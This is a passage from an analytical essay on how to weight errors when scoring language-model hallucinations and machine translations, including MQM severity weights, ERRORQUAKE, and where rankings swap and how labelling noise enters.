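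$$w(c) = 1 + \log(1 + d_c)$$

A claim that matches no concept in the graph gets a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, a concept with 10 links gets 3.4 and one with 100 links gets 5.6, so the most heavily studied proteins count for more without dominating the score. Each claim also gets a penalty $\rho(c)$ of 0 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if nobody can verify it and 1 if the evidence refutes it. The score is the weighted average penalty:

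$$HS^w = \frac{\sum_c w(c)\,\rho(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

The weights greatly change how some models rank. On 800 questions about proteins, Grok-4.1-Fast had the second-lowest average penalty without weights (0.187) and the second-highest with them (0.352). Its errors were evidently concentrated on well-connected concepts.

A separate experiment offers some evidence that errors spread through an agent's reasoning. The model Intern-S1-Pro failed 141 of 346 protein questions. Feng and colleagues replaced false claims in its reasoning with corrections, then let it continue from there. It reached the right answer in 65 of those 141 cases (46%), so false intermediate claims probably caused many of the failures.

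Correcting claims about well-connected concepts rescued the answer more often than correcting claims about rare ones, but this doesn't establish that errors about well-connected concepts spread further. Those errors may do more to determine the answer, which would support giving them more weight. Alternatively, errors about rare concepts may be harder to recover from, which would make them worse. In one passage, Feng and colleagues describe rare concepts as dominating the severity of failures, yet their formula gives those concepts the smallest bonus. They reply that how far an error spreads is separate from how easily someone can repair it. The distinction is fair, but they did not test whether a concept's number of links predicts how far errors about it spread.

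Giving extra weight to the first error in a chain can also count the same damage twice. If one false claim leads to four more in the same response, the evaluator already counts five errors, and a heavier weight on the first penalizes the response again. The extra weight makes more sense for damage outside the text, such as false conclusions that a reader draws. Even then, the number of links in the literature is a rough proxy for the number of conclusions that depend on the claim.

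### Unsupported claims may be true

Contradicted claims arguably deserve a larger penalty than unsupported ones because some unsupported claims are correct. In *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2022), a study of automatic summaries, Cao, Dong and Cheung found that much of the content readers could not infer from the source document was still consistent with what was known about the world. Such additions can help, for example when an article mentions "the prime minister" and the summary supplies the correct name.

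If a false unsupported claim does as much harm as a contradicted one, and a true unsupported claim does none, a reasonable weight for an unsupported claim is the probability that it is false. Feng and colleagues use a weight of 0.5, which would then be right if half of such claims were false, but they present it as a design choice, not an estimate.

The weight given to inconclusive claims can determine most of the score. In the sample that annotators checked for Song and colleagues, where contradictions were rare, the error rate is 3% if inconclusive claims have no weight, 24% if they have a weight of 0.5, and 45% if they count as much as contradicted claims.

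The argument is weaker where the text is supposed to be a record. Suppose a clinical note says that the patient reported no allergies, but nobody asked. The patient may have none, but the next doctor will believe that someone checked. A model is also less likely to guess correctly about a private patient than about a prime minister, who probably appears many times in its training data. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the probability that an unsupported claim is false for the setting in which people will use the text.

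A claim can also be true and still mislead. Reiter cites a basketball report that says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. A fact-checker that takes each claim on its own won't penalize the second one, although most readers will wrongly believe that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter thinks any statement with this effect should count as a hallucination.

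### Errors that repeat and errors that come and go

Some false answers appear however the user words the question, while others appear only with certain wordings. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that these two types of error do different kinds of harm. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. A related model, Llama3-8B, changed its answer when the order changed.

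Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on eight benchmarks. They varied the prompts by reordering the options, reordering the worked examples or paraphrasing the text. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct each answered about 35% of the questions correctly. But Llama2-13B-Chat gave different answers across prompts to 61% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct to 31%. Average accuracy hardly changed with the prompt, so it did not show how often individual answers changed.

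According to Ganesh and colleagues, erratic errors confuse users, erode trust and let people pick whichever answer suits them, while persistent errors spread misinformation. They didn't measure either harm, and it isn't obvious which deserves more weight. If each user asks a question once, a persistent error misleads all of them, while an error that appears with a fifth of the wordings misleads about a fifth. An error rate averaged over many wordings already reflects this difference, so giving persistent errors additional weight needs another justification.

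The best reason to count persistent errors more heavily is that they are harder to catch, because asking again gives the same wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues provide some support for this. They examined four methods that try to detect hallucinations from signs of a model's uncertainty, and found that the methods' scores separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones more reliably than correct from incorrect ones. A developer who filters responses with such methods will probably remove more of the erratic errors and let more of the persistent ones reach users. These were basic methods, and newer ones may do better.

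Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide errors by whether rewording the prompt, changing the instructions or sampling the text differently ever produces the right answer. They found that correction methods worked far better on errors where one of these changes could recover the answer. They also separate confident errors from responses that express doubt, reasoning that a confident error gives the reader no reason to check. This seems a good reason to give confident errors more weight, although it too rests on argument rather than measurements of what readers do.

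The two studies can classify the same error in opposite ways. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to 29 of 30 wordings of a question and the right answer to the last. The answers to two wordings chosen at random will match about 93% of the time, which is above the 80% threshold that Ganesh and colleagues use for a persistent error. Kim and colleagues would classify the error as recoverable because the model answered correctly once. The classification matters to a developer deciding what to fix first, but someone who asks the question once will almost certainly get the wrong answer either way.

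### Do models with similar error rates make equally serious errors?

Even if some errors are much worse than others, weighting them can change how models rank only if the models make grave and trivial errors in different proportions. If the proportions were the same, a weighted sum would rank the models in the same order as a simple count.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tests whether some kinds of error count more than others. The study covers 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 10,000 questions on eight subjects, including law, history and finance. Other language models graded each response from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4.

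To summarize the grades, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use to describe how large earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude increases:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm$$

Here $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, $a$ sets the overall level, and $b$ measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. If $b = 1$, each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. A lower $b$ means a larger share of the errors are severe.

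The main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of $b$ (their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap). Wang concludes that researchers should report severity alongside the error rate.

The figure of 85 is hard to verify. It depends on human grades for 186,521 responses, and the appendix the paper cites for these grades doesn't describe them. In the much smaller human study that Wang does describe, three people graded 519 responses from 15 models. Their average grades were reliable (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but there were only about 35 responses per model. With the grades from language models, the number of pairs falls to 31.

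Those grades are noisy. Agreement between two model judges was only 0.37, and the reliability of their average was 0.55. An expert who reviewed 340 of the responses graded 2 thought that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. The results also depend on the half-point steps. When Wang merged the nine grades into seven, the correlation between the old and new rankings of models by $b$ was 0.43, and with five grades it was 0.16. Both were far below the 0.85 that Wang had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking. Yet in a pilot study, human graders reliably distinguished only six of the nine grades.

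A further claim is that larger models make a greater share of grave errors, but this result reverses when the severity cutoff is set differently. The formula applies only above this cutoff, which Wang let a statistical procedure choose separately for each model. Among models that use all their parameters for every word, the correlation between size and $b$ was −0.56 with these separate cutoffs and +0.84 with a cutoff of 1.5 for every model. According to Wang, the first figure describes only the gravest errors and the second describes errors more generally, but a weighting scheme could hardly rely on a result whose sign depends on the cutoff.

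Even the number of questions is inconsistent. The paper describes eight subjects with 1,250 questions each, which makes 10,000, but it also describes five difficulty levels per subject with 100 questions each, which makes 4,000. The benchmark grew from 4,000 questions to 10,000 between versions, and the paper mixes results from both.

The most serious problem is that $b$ doesn't measure how many grave errors a model makes. Wang's leading example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 ($b = 0.655$) with Ministral-14B ($b = 1.122$), both with an error rate of 58.6%. The lower value should mean that DeepSeek-V3.2 is more prone to grave errors. But the paper's own counts, scaled to a million questions, look different:

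| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 makes fewer errors than Ministral-14B at three of these levels and almost the same number at the fourth. The cutoffs probably explain the gap in $b$. In the paper's full results, the calculation starts at a severity of 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so the two values of $b$ describe different parts of the scale.

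The counts provide better evidence that severity varies. Wang found 58 pairs of models that had similar error rates but differed in their number of errors of severity 3 or more by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Across all 21 models, such errors ranged from about 3,000 to 63,000 per million questions.

In the 4,000-question version, the five models with the lowest error rates also had the five highest rates of errors graded 3 or more. Counting all errors equally would therefore have ranked the five most dangerous models first. But these were all small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the second judge often failed to grade their responses. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 responses got two grades. Its error rate was 28.5% in that version and 49.7% in the larger one, so the pattern may partly reflect the grading.

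### The case for equal weights

Counting all errors equally gives a result that is easy to understand. Anyone can interpret a report that 4% of a model's claims are false, but a weighted score of 2.3 means little without the weights. Equal weights also leave less room for manipulation. In the paracetamol example, a developer could put response A ahead by giving the dose error a weight of 2, or put response B ahead by giving it a weight of 4, and either weight might sound reasonable.

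Equal weights also require fewer disputable judgements. Annotators still have to decide whether each claim is true, but not whether a false one is minor or major, or whether it matters to the user. The low agreement between Wang's judges suggests that these extra decisions can add a lot of noise, and heavy weights amplify it.

The best-known statistical argument for equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). To predict an outcome, such as how well students will do in graduate school, researchers often combine several measures and use past cases to find the best weight for each. Dawes found that equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as the fitted weights, and sometimes better. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, especially when the sample is small and the outcome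 is hard to predict.

The result holds only if the researcher chooses relevant measures and knows whether a higher value of each one points to a better or worse outcome. The measures must also be on a common scale, which usually means dividing each by its standard deviation, or how much it typically varies. Equal weights work best when the measures tend to rise and fall together, because the weighted sum then changes little whichever measure gets the most weight.

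Error counts meet the condition about direction, since more errors are worse, but not the condition about scale. Suppose the number of minor errors per response has a standard deviation of 2, and 1% of responses contain one grave error, so the number of grave errors has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing each count by its standard deviation makes a grave error count about 20 times as much as a minor one. Dawes's method therefore gives individual errors very unequal weights, and his result doesn't support counting every error equally.

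The difference can be large. Let $m$ and $g$ be the numbers of minor and grave errors in a response, with standard deviations $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_g$, and suppose that the harm is $m + wg$. If the two counts are uncorrelated, the correlation between harm and the plain count $m + g$ is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_m^2 + w\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_g^2)(\sigma_m^2 + w^2\sigma_g^2)}}$$

With the standard deviations above, the results are:

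| Harm of a grave error relative to a minor one | Correlation of the plain count with harm | Correlation of Dawes's sum with harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 100 times | 0.24 | 0.83 |

If grave errors are ten times as harmful as minor ones, the plain count is nearly as good as Dawes's sum. If they are a hundred times as harmful, the count is a poor guide to harm, because it mostly reflects minor errors while most of the harm comes from grave ones. A correlation between the two kinds of error would help only somewhat. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would raise the count's correlation with harm from 0.24 to 0.42.

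There is little direct evidence on how closely minor and grave errors are related. Wang tried to predict each model's number of grave errors on hard questions from the severity of its errors on easy ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.44, and the predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models. The test varied the difficulty of the questions as well as the severity of the errors, but it suggests that a model's common errors are an unreliable guide to how many rare, grave ones it makes.

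Dividing by the standard deviation isn't a good way to set weights, because it gives rare errors more weight regardless of how much harm they do. A misspelled name that appeared in 1% of responses would count 20 times as much as a common minor error. And in a test of 100 responses, there is a 37% chance that an error with a 1% rate won't appear at all, in which case its standard deviation is zero and its weight is undefined.

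A plain count is therefore easiest to defend when no error can do much more harm than another, as in a quiz, or when the models being compared make similar proportions of grave errors, as two versions of one model might. Otherwise the answer depends on whether $w\sigma_g$ exceeds $\sigma_m$, meaning that grave errors account for more of the variation in harm than minor ones do. In this example, they do when a grave error is more than 20 times as harmful as a minor one.

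## Where do the weights in general use come from, and do they change rankings?

Evaluators have taken weights from an existing standard, picked values that gave stable or convenient scores, fitted weights to people's overall ratings, or relied on their own sense of what matters. Most published weights don't come from studying the consequences of errors, though those consequences determine whether a grave error is more than 20 times as harmful as a minor one. The best-documented case is machine translation.

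### Why a major translation error counts five times as much as a minor one

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for describing translation errors, came out of two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Evaluators select the error types they need from a hierarchy that includes mistranslation, omission and grammar, and give them weights.

Freitag and colleagues adapted MQM for their study of translation from English to German and from Chinese to English. For each language pair, professional translators marked errors in ten translations of the same news texts, most of them by machines and two or three by people. The researchers set the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights for a major error from 1 up to the 10 that the MQM standard recommended. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of the translations with an ability to tell them apart.

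They measured stability by resampling, which means drawing new test sets at random from the annotated data and ranking the systems again on each. A ranking that often changes depends too much on which sentences are in the test. Even a stable score is of little use if it gives every system almost the same result.

The weight of 5 was chosen using only the errors that the translators marked, not any harm to people who relied on the translations. Resampling would have favoured 5 even if major errors had done readers a hundred times as much harm as minor ones.

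The scheme has three exceptions, based on reasoning about the errors themselves. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors gets 25 points, the same as five major errors. Purely subjective objections get zero. Minor punctuation errors get 0.1, because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. Freitag and colleagues wanted punctuation to matter mainly when two systems were otherwise equal.

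### One framework, several sets of numbers

Later studies attribute different weights to MQM. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) scores how well Google Translate preserved the emotion in Chinese social media posts. It weights minor, major and critical errors at 1, 5 and 10, and describes these weights as MQM's suggestion. *LQM*, which covers Arabic dialects, uses 1, 5 and 25 and attributes them to the original MQM equation.

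*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a newer system, entered in a shared task for automatic judges of translation. FACET replaces these numbers with grades from 1 to 4, based on criteria from the organizers' guidelines for human evaluators, and adds up the grades.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) | 5 | Not used |
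| Qian and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| *LQM* | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Kim and colleagues (FACET) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | Not used |

A convention makes results comparable only if everyone follows it. Two of these schemes cite MQM for the weight of a critical error, but a critical error counts twice as much as a major error in one and five times as much in the other.

The rest of the formula can also cancel a weight. For a sentence of $L$ words whose errors have weights $s_i$, *LQM* calculates

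$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i}{L}\right)\right)$$

A 12-word sentence scores zero if it has one critical error, three major errors or twelve minor ones. Any weight of 12 or more for the critical error would give the same result, so the weight of 25 makes a difference only in longer sentences. The test sentences come from transcribed conversation, where short sentences are common.

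FACET uses the numbers on its scale as weights. Grade 1 is a slight change of wording that doesn't affect the message, and grade 4 is a distortion that makes the translation unfaithful. The grades rank errors by severity, but numbering them from 1 to 4 doesn't show that an unfaithful translation is as bad as four slight changes of wording. Adding up the half-point grades in ERRORQUAKE would raise the same problem.

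FACET also bases severity on error type in one case. Its instructions give the highest severity grade to hallucinated content that the source doesn't support, so an invented adjective would get the same grade as an invented diagnosis.

Convenience can also influence the choice of weights. Qian and colleagues mention that their preferred weights produce scores between −100 and 0, which let them reuse prompts written for a 100-point scale.

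### Fitting weights to overall ratings

Another approach is to ask people how good a whole text is, then find the weights that best reproduce their answers. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) collected the data for this. Annotators marked each error in English-to-German translations as minor or major, then rated each segment from 0 to 100. They could also mark content as missing.

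Segments with more errors tended to get lower ratings. The correlations were −0.20 for the number of minor errors, −0.52 for major errors and −0.45 for missing content. These correlations are not weights, because they depend on how much each count varies between segments as well as on how much each error lowers the rating. An error that severely lowers the rating of every segment it appears in can still have a weak correlation with ratings if it is rare enough.

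If minor and major errors occur independently of each other, the ratio of their best-fitting weights is

$$\frac{w_{\text{major}}}{w_{\text{minor}}} = \frac{r_{\text{major}}}{r_{\text{minor}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{minor}}}{\sigma_{\text{major}}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation with the rating and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the count. The correlations alone give a ratio of 2.6. Minor errors made up nearly two-thirds of the marks or more, so their number probably varied more, which would raise the ratio.

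Kocmi and colleagues also searched for the best ratio by trying a range of weights. The weighted sum matched the ratings best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This is close to the ratio of 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for a different reason.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators first had to complete a tutorial that told them what ratings to give. They had to move the slider to 80 after marking a minor error in one example, and to 20 after marking a major error in another. The minor error took 20 points off the rating and the major one took off 80, a ratio of 4. In a third example, a missing noun counted as a major error and lowered the rating by 95 points to 5, which gives a ratio of 4.75. The best-fitting ratio of 4.8 may partly reflect what the annotators learned from the tutorial.

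In the study, annotators graded missing content as minor or major like any other error, so the fitted formula includes it in those two counts and gives it no separate weight. The correlation of −0.45 therefore can't show whether an omission lowers a rating more than a mistranslation of the same severity.

Summing errors with fixed weights also discards some of the annotators' judgment. Kocmi and colleagues compared their results with an earlier MQM evaluation of the same translations, using a rank correlation that would be 1 if the two ordered every segment alike. The correlation was 0.227 for one group's overall ratings and 0.170 for a weighted sum of the errors the same group marked. For the other group, the figures were 0.250 and 0.236. This may be partly because annotators sometimes marked a single grammatical mistake in two places, so the sum counted it twice, while a person giving an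 overall rating could count it once.

Even a perfect fit would only show how much annotators think an error lowers the quality of a translation.

### Weights made for hallucination scores

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, designed a weighted score for responses that ignore or misread part of the user's request, which they call intent hallucinations. Such a response can be factually correct. A language model splits the request into constraints and sorts them into three groups: mandatory, important and optional. It then checks whether the response satisfies each one. If $\alpha_g$ is the weight of group $g$, $C_g$ is the set of constraints in it, and $S(c, y)$ is 1 when response $y$ satisfies constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise, then

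$$\text{ConstraintScore} = 10 \cdot \frac{\sum_g \alpha_g \sum_{c \in C_g} S(c,y)}{\sum_g \alpha_g |C_g|}$$

The grouping follows grammatical role. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory, quantities and qualifiers are important, and everything else, including exclusions, is optional. This order seems reasonable for many requests, but it depends little on what the user cares about. When someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, the quantity matters most. When someone asks for an antibiotic other than penicillin, the exclusion may matter most.

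One of their own test questions shows the effect. It asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the eighteenth century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o's list began with Ferdinand Magellan, and acknowledged that he was from Portugal. Suppose the three groups have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the model treats the request as three mandatory constraints (European explorers, sailing around the world, the date), one important constraint (three names) and one optional constraint (the excluded birthplaces). A list that breaks only the last of these scores

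$$10 \cdot \frac{3 \cdot 3 + 2}{3 \cdot 3 + 2 + 1} \approx 9.2$$

Hao and colleagues interpret a score of 9 or more as strong adherence. With equal weights, the same list would score 8, which they interpret as partial adherence.

They report that ConstraintScore was much closer to human scores than a language model's direct rating was. Over 1,000 responses, the average squared difference from the human scores was 0.50 for ConstraintScore and 4.72 for the direct rating. However, the instructions told the human annotators to calculate a ConstraintScore with the same three groups. The result shows that the model checks constraints much as people do, but it can't show that the groups have the right weights, because both scores used the same weights.

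Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, come closer to weighting by harm. They tested models that answer questions about images, using 2,170 pairs of questions and images. Annotators gave each question a risk level from 1 to 5, depending on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A question about the colour of a car, for example, has a risk of 1. If $M(x)$ is a hallucination score for the answer to question $x$, and $r_x$ is the question's risk, the weighted score is

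$$M_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_x r_x M(x)}{\sum_x r_x}$$

Each question has one weight, which applies to any error in the answer. If a model is asked the size of a tumour, an answer that is slightly too large is penalised as much as one that is ten times too large, unless $M$ captures the difference. Again, the highest risk gets five times the weight of the lowest only because of how the scale is numbered.

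Zhou and colleagues say weighting by risk brought their scores closer to human judgement. They compared four scores and a random one with human annotations. Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Score | Kappa, unweighted | Kappa, weighted | Correlation, unweighted | Correlation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall grade for severity | 0.553 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.602 |
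| Any hallucination in the response | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Share of faulty claims | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.356 | 0.330 |
| Average severity per claim | 0.287 | 0.260 | 0.344 | 0.350 |
| Random | −0.012 | −0.001 | −0.014 | 0.100 |

Weighting raised kappa for the overall grade and slightly lowered it for the other three scores. It also raised the random score's correlation with the annotators by 0.114, about four times the gain for the overall grade. Random scores contain no information about hallucinations, so changes of this size can come from chance alone.

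Even a larger gain wouldn't justify the weights. Zhou and colleagues' formula suggests that they gave riskier questions more influence over the measure of agreement. If so, a higher kappa means that the model and the annotators agreed more often on those questions, not that the annotators considered a wrong answer to a level-5 question five times as bad.

### When do two systems swap places?

None of these origins gives much reason to prefer a weight of 5 to, say, 4 or 8. But the choice may not matter if the same system wins either way. To check, an evaluator can find the weight at which the order changes, as with the two paracetamol answers. Suppose system A averages $m_A$ minor errors and $g_A$ major errors per segment, and system B averages $m_B$ and $g_B$. If a major error has weight $w$, the two systems tie when $m_A + wg_A = m_B + wg_B$, which happens at

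$$w^* = \frac{m_B - m_A}{g_A - g_B}$$

If A makes fewer errors of both kinds, $w^*$ is negative and A ranks higher at any weight. If $w^*$ is positive, one system makes more minor errors and the other makes more major ones, and the ranking changes at $w^*$.

Freitag and colleagues published the points that each system lost to minor and major errors, so anyone can calculate $w^*$ for their systems. From English to German, eTranslation lost 1.16 points per segment to minor errors and 1.18 to major ones. Tencent lost 1.22 and 1.15. Dividing the points for major errors by 5 gives 0.236 and 0.230 major errors per segment, if a failed segment still counts as five. The systems therefore tie at

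$$w^* = \frac{1.22 - 1.16}{0.236 - 0.230} = 10$$

| Weight of a major error | eTranslation | Tencent | Fewer points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.45 | eTranslation |
| 5 | 2.34 | 2.37 | eTranslation |
| 10 | 3.52 | 3.52 | Tie |
| 20 | 5.88 | 5.82 | Tencent |

The published figures have only two decimal places, so the true value of $w^*$ could be anywhere from about 6 to 18. But even at a weight of 20, the systems differ by only 1%. Their ranking changes because they are almost equally good, and treating them as tied would lose little.

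In the same calculation for all 90 pairs of translations in the study, 45 for each language pair, only two pairs change order as the weight rises from 2 to just over 10. One is eTranslation and Tencent. The other is Tencent and OPPO from Chinese to English, which tie at a weight of about 5 and had published scores of 5.19 and 5.20. About six more pairs change order between weights of 1 and 2.

The ranking is stable for a different reason in each language pair. From English to German, translations with fewer major errors usually had fewer minor ones too. From Chinese to English, the points lost to minor errors ranged only from 0.74 to 0.82, while those lost to major errors ranged from 2.71 to 5.08, so major errors determined most of the order at any weight above 2. In the notation of the earlier comparison with plain counts, $w\sigma_g$ was far larger than $\sigma_m$.

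Qian and colleagues also tested how sensitive their scores were to the weights, but their test answers a different question. They drew two random samples of 5,000 posts, scored both with the same weights, ranked the scores and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times for each set of weights and averaged the results:

| Minor, major, critical | Average correlation |
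|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10 | 0.271 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 0.053 |
| 1, 5, 15 | 0.049 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 0.052 |

They conclude that 1, 5 and 10 are the most stable weights, but it is unclear what these correlations measure. Two independent random samples contain different posts in no shared order, so pairing their scores by position should give an average correlation close to 0 with any weights. Sorting both lists of scores first should give a correlation close to 1. Neither procedure would produce 0.27 for one set of weights and 0.05 for the others. The study covered only one translation system, so it couldn't show whether the weights change which system ranks first.

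### Which weights change the result?

In the data from Freitag and colleagues, the weight that got the most attention matters less than the 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. Punctuation errors, which software can fix, made up 20% of all the errors that annotators marked from English to German, and almost none were major. Tohoku-AIP-NTT came first among the machines with 2.02 penalty points, although its punctuation penalty was five times OPPO's. If minor punctuation errors had the same weight as other minor errors, Tohoku-AIP-NTT would have about 2.6 points and fall behind OPPO and eTranslation, which would each have about 2.4.

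There are good reasons for the low weight, and most readers would probably agree with them. But a weight deserves more attention when it applies to a large share of the errors and systems differ in how many of those errors they make. A sensitivity test that varies only the weight of major errors would not test the low weight.

Weighting by type could even reverse the main finding of the study, that professional human translations were better than machine translations. From Chinese to English, the human translators averaged 3.53 points and the machines 5.33. But the humans lost more points than the machines to omissions and additions:

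| Points per segment, Chinese to English | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.646 | 0.505 |
| Additions | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Everything else | 2.769 | 4.797 |

If omissions and additions counted nine times as much as they do, the humans and machines would tie at about 9.6 points, and with any larger factor the machines would score better. Omissions and additions are the translation errors that most resemble missing and invented information in a chatbot's answer, so an evaluator who used the data to study hallucination might weight them heavily. But Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes sacrifice accuracy to make the text read better. A factor of nine would penalize a phrase deliberately added to help the reader as if it were a fabrication.

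Both reversals happened because the systems made different kinds of errors, which also explains Grok-4.1-Fast's fall in the biomedical tests. An evaluator can look for such cases by comparing the systems' errors in each category before choosing weights.

### What a heavy weight does to labelling mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. A heavy weight on a rare kind of error also multiplies the effect on the score of every mistake in labelling that kind.

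Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A makes 10 grave errors and 200 minor ones, and model B makes 5 grave errors and 300 minor ones. If a grave error has a weight of 25 and a minor error a weight of 1, A's penalty is $250 + 200 = 450$ and B's is $125 + 300 = 425$, so B ranks higher. If the labeller wrongly grades 2% of minor errors as grave, four of A's errors and six of B's each add 24 points. A's penalty rises to 546 and B's to 569, so A ranks higher. Ten wrong labels out of 515 reverse the ranking, even though the labeller mislabels minor errors at the same rate for both models.

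In general, if a share $e$ of minor errors receives the grave label, a minor error costs $1 + e(w - 1)$ points on average. The weight of a grave error relative to a minor one is then not $w$ but

$$w_{\text{actual}} = \frac{w}{1 + e(w - 1)}$$

| Minor errors graded as grave | $w = 5$ | $w = 25$ | $w = 100$ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 100 | None |
| 2% | 4.6 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 50 |
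| 10% | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5 |

However large $w$ is, the actual ratio never exceeds $1/e$. If the labeller misgrades 10% of minor errors, an evaluator who weights grave errors 100 times as heavily as minor ones gets an actual ratio of about 9. Raising the weight further could not bring the ratio above 10, while halving the number of misgraded errors would nearly double it.

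Real mistakes in grading severity are probably common. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators with MQM experience mark errors in the same translations twice, two months apart. Of the marks, 29.3% overlapped with one from the other round, and 16.9% overlapped and had the same severity, so overlapping marks agreed on severity about 58% of the time. Between different groups of annotators, the figure was about 47%. About two-thirds of the errors in these evaluations were minor, so assigning severities at random in those proportions would produce agreement about 56% of the time.

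Annotators also miss grave errors. To check their attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. The annotators using MQM marked only 76% of these passages as errors. If annotators miss the same share of every model's grave errors, the effect is the same as lowering the weight of a grave error by that share.

False alarms in responses without errors cause a different problem, because they add noise to the comparison between models. Suppose the labeller wrongly finds a grave error in 1% of responses. Each model in the example then gets about 10 false grave errors, which adds about 250 points to each penalty and leaves the expected difference between them unchanged. But the number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about three per model. With a weight of 25, this gives the difference between the two penalties a standard deviation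 of about 110 points, when the true difference is only 25. With a weight of 1 for false alarms, the standard deviation would be between 4 and 5 points.

Rankings can stay mostly the same despite noisy annotations if annotators make similar mistakes about every system. Two MQM evaluations of the same translations found averages of 0.53 and 3.37 errors per segment, a sixfold difference that Kocmi and colleagues attribute mainly to the annotators. The two evaluations still ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the harshest annotator for Chinese to English gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient gave 3.50. This difference had little effect on the ranking because each annotator scored all ten translations of the same documents.

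A judge's mistakes are more serious when they affect one system more than others. FACET, which uses GPT-4.1 mini as its judge, gave post-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3 but translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3, behind many machine systems. Its developers think the judge may penalize translators who follow the source wording less closely, but they had no human ratings to test this. If they are right, changing the weights would not solve the problem, because some of the errors being weighted would not be real.

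The part of FACET that looks for inconsistent names and terms kept wrongly flagging ordinary grammatical endings, mostly at grade 1, the lowest grade, so the developers dropped all grade-1 errors from that part. Giving those errors zero weight was sensible, but it worked because the unreliable labels were also the least important.

Chance also affects the weight at which two models swap ranks. In the example, B makes 100 more minor errors and 5 fewer grave ones, so $w^* = 100/5 = 20$. Even with perfect labels, the difference of 5 grave errors has a standard error of nearly 4. If the true difference were 9, the models would swap at a weight of about 11, and if it were 1, they would swap at 100. An evaluator who reports $w^*$ should therefore resample the responses and report a range.

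Narrowing that range takes a lot of annotation. Freitag and colleagues estimated that annotators must rate 951 segments per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to get a ranking that correlates at 0.9 with the one from the full data. Both estimates are for a weight of 5, and a heavier weight on a rarer kind of error would generally require more segments.

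## How do clinical measures weight errors by consequence?

Clinical measures ought to come closer than translation measures to weighting errors by the harm they cause, because doctors can grade an error by what it might do to a patient, while translators grade it by how much it spoils the text. The most detailed attempts concern chest X-rays. A model writes a report from the image, and an evaluator compares it with a radiologist's reference report.

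### Counting errors in radiology reports

The early measures didn't grade severity. RadCliQ, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines several automatic measures of how similar two reports are, weighted so that the result tracks the number of errors radiologists find. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review, describes it as a weighted sum of two measures, one of shared wording and one of shared medical terms and relations, while *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists four components. In both descriptions, the weights apply to the similarity measures rather than the errors, so they don't reflect which errors are worse.

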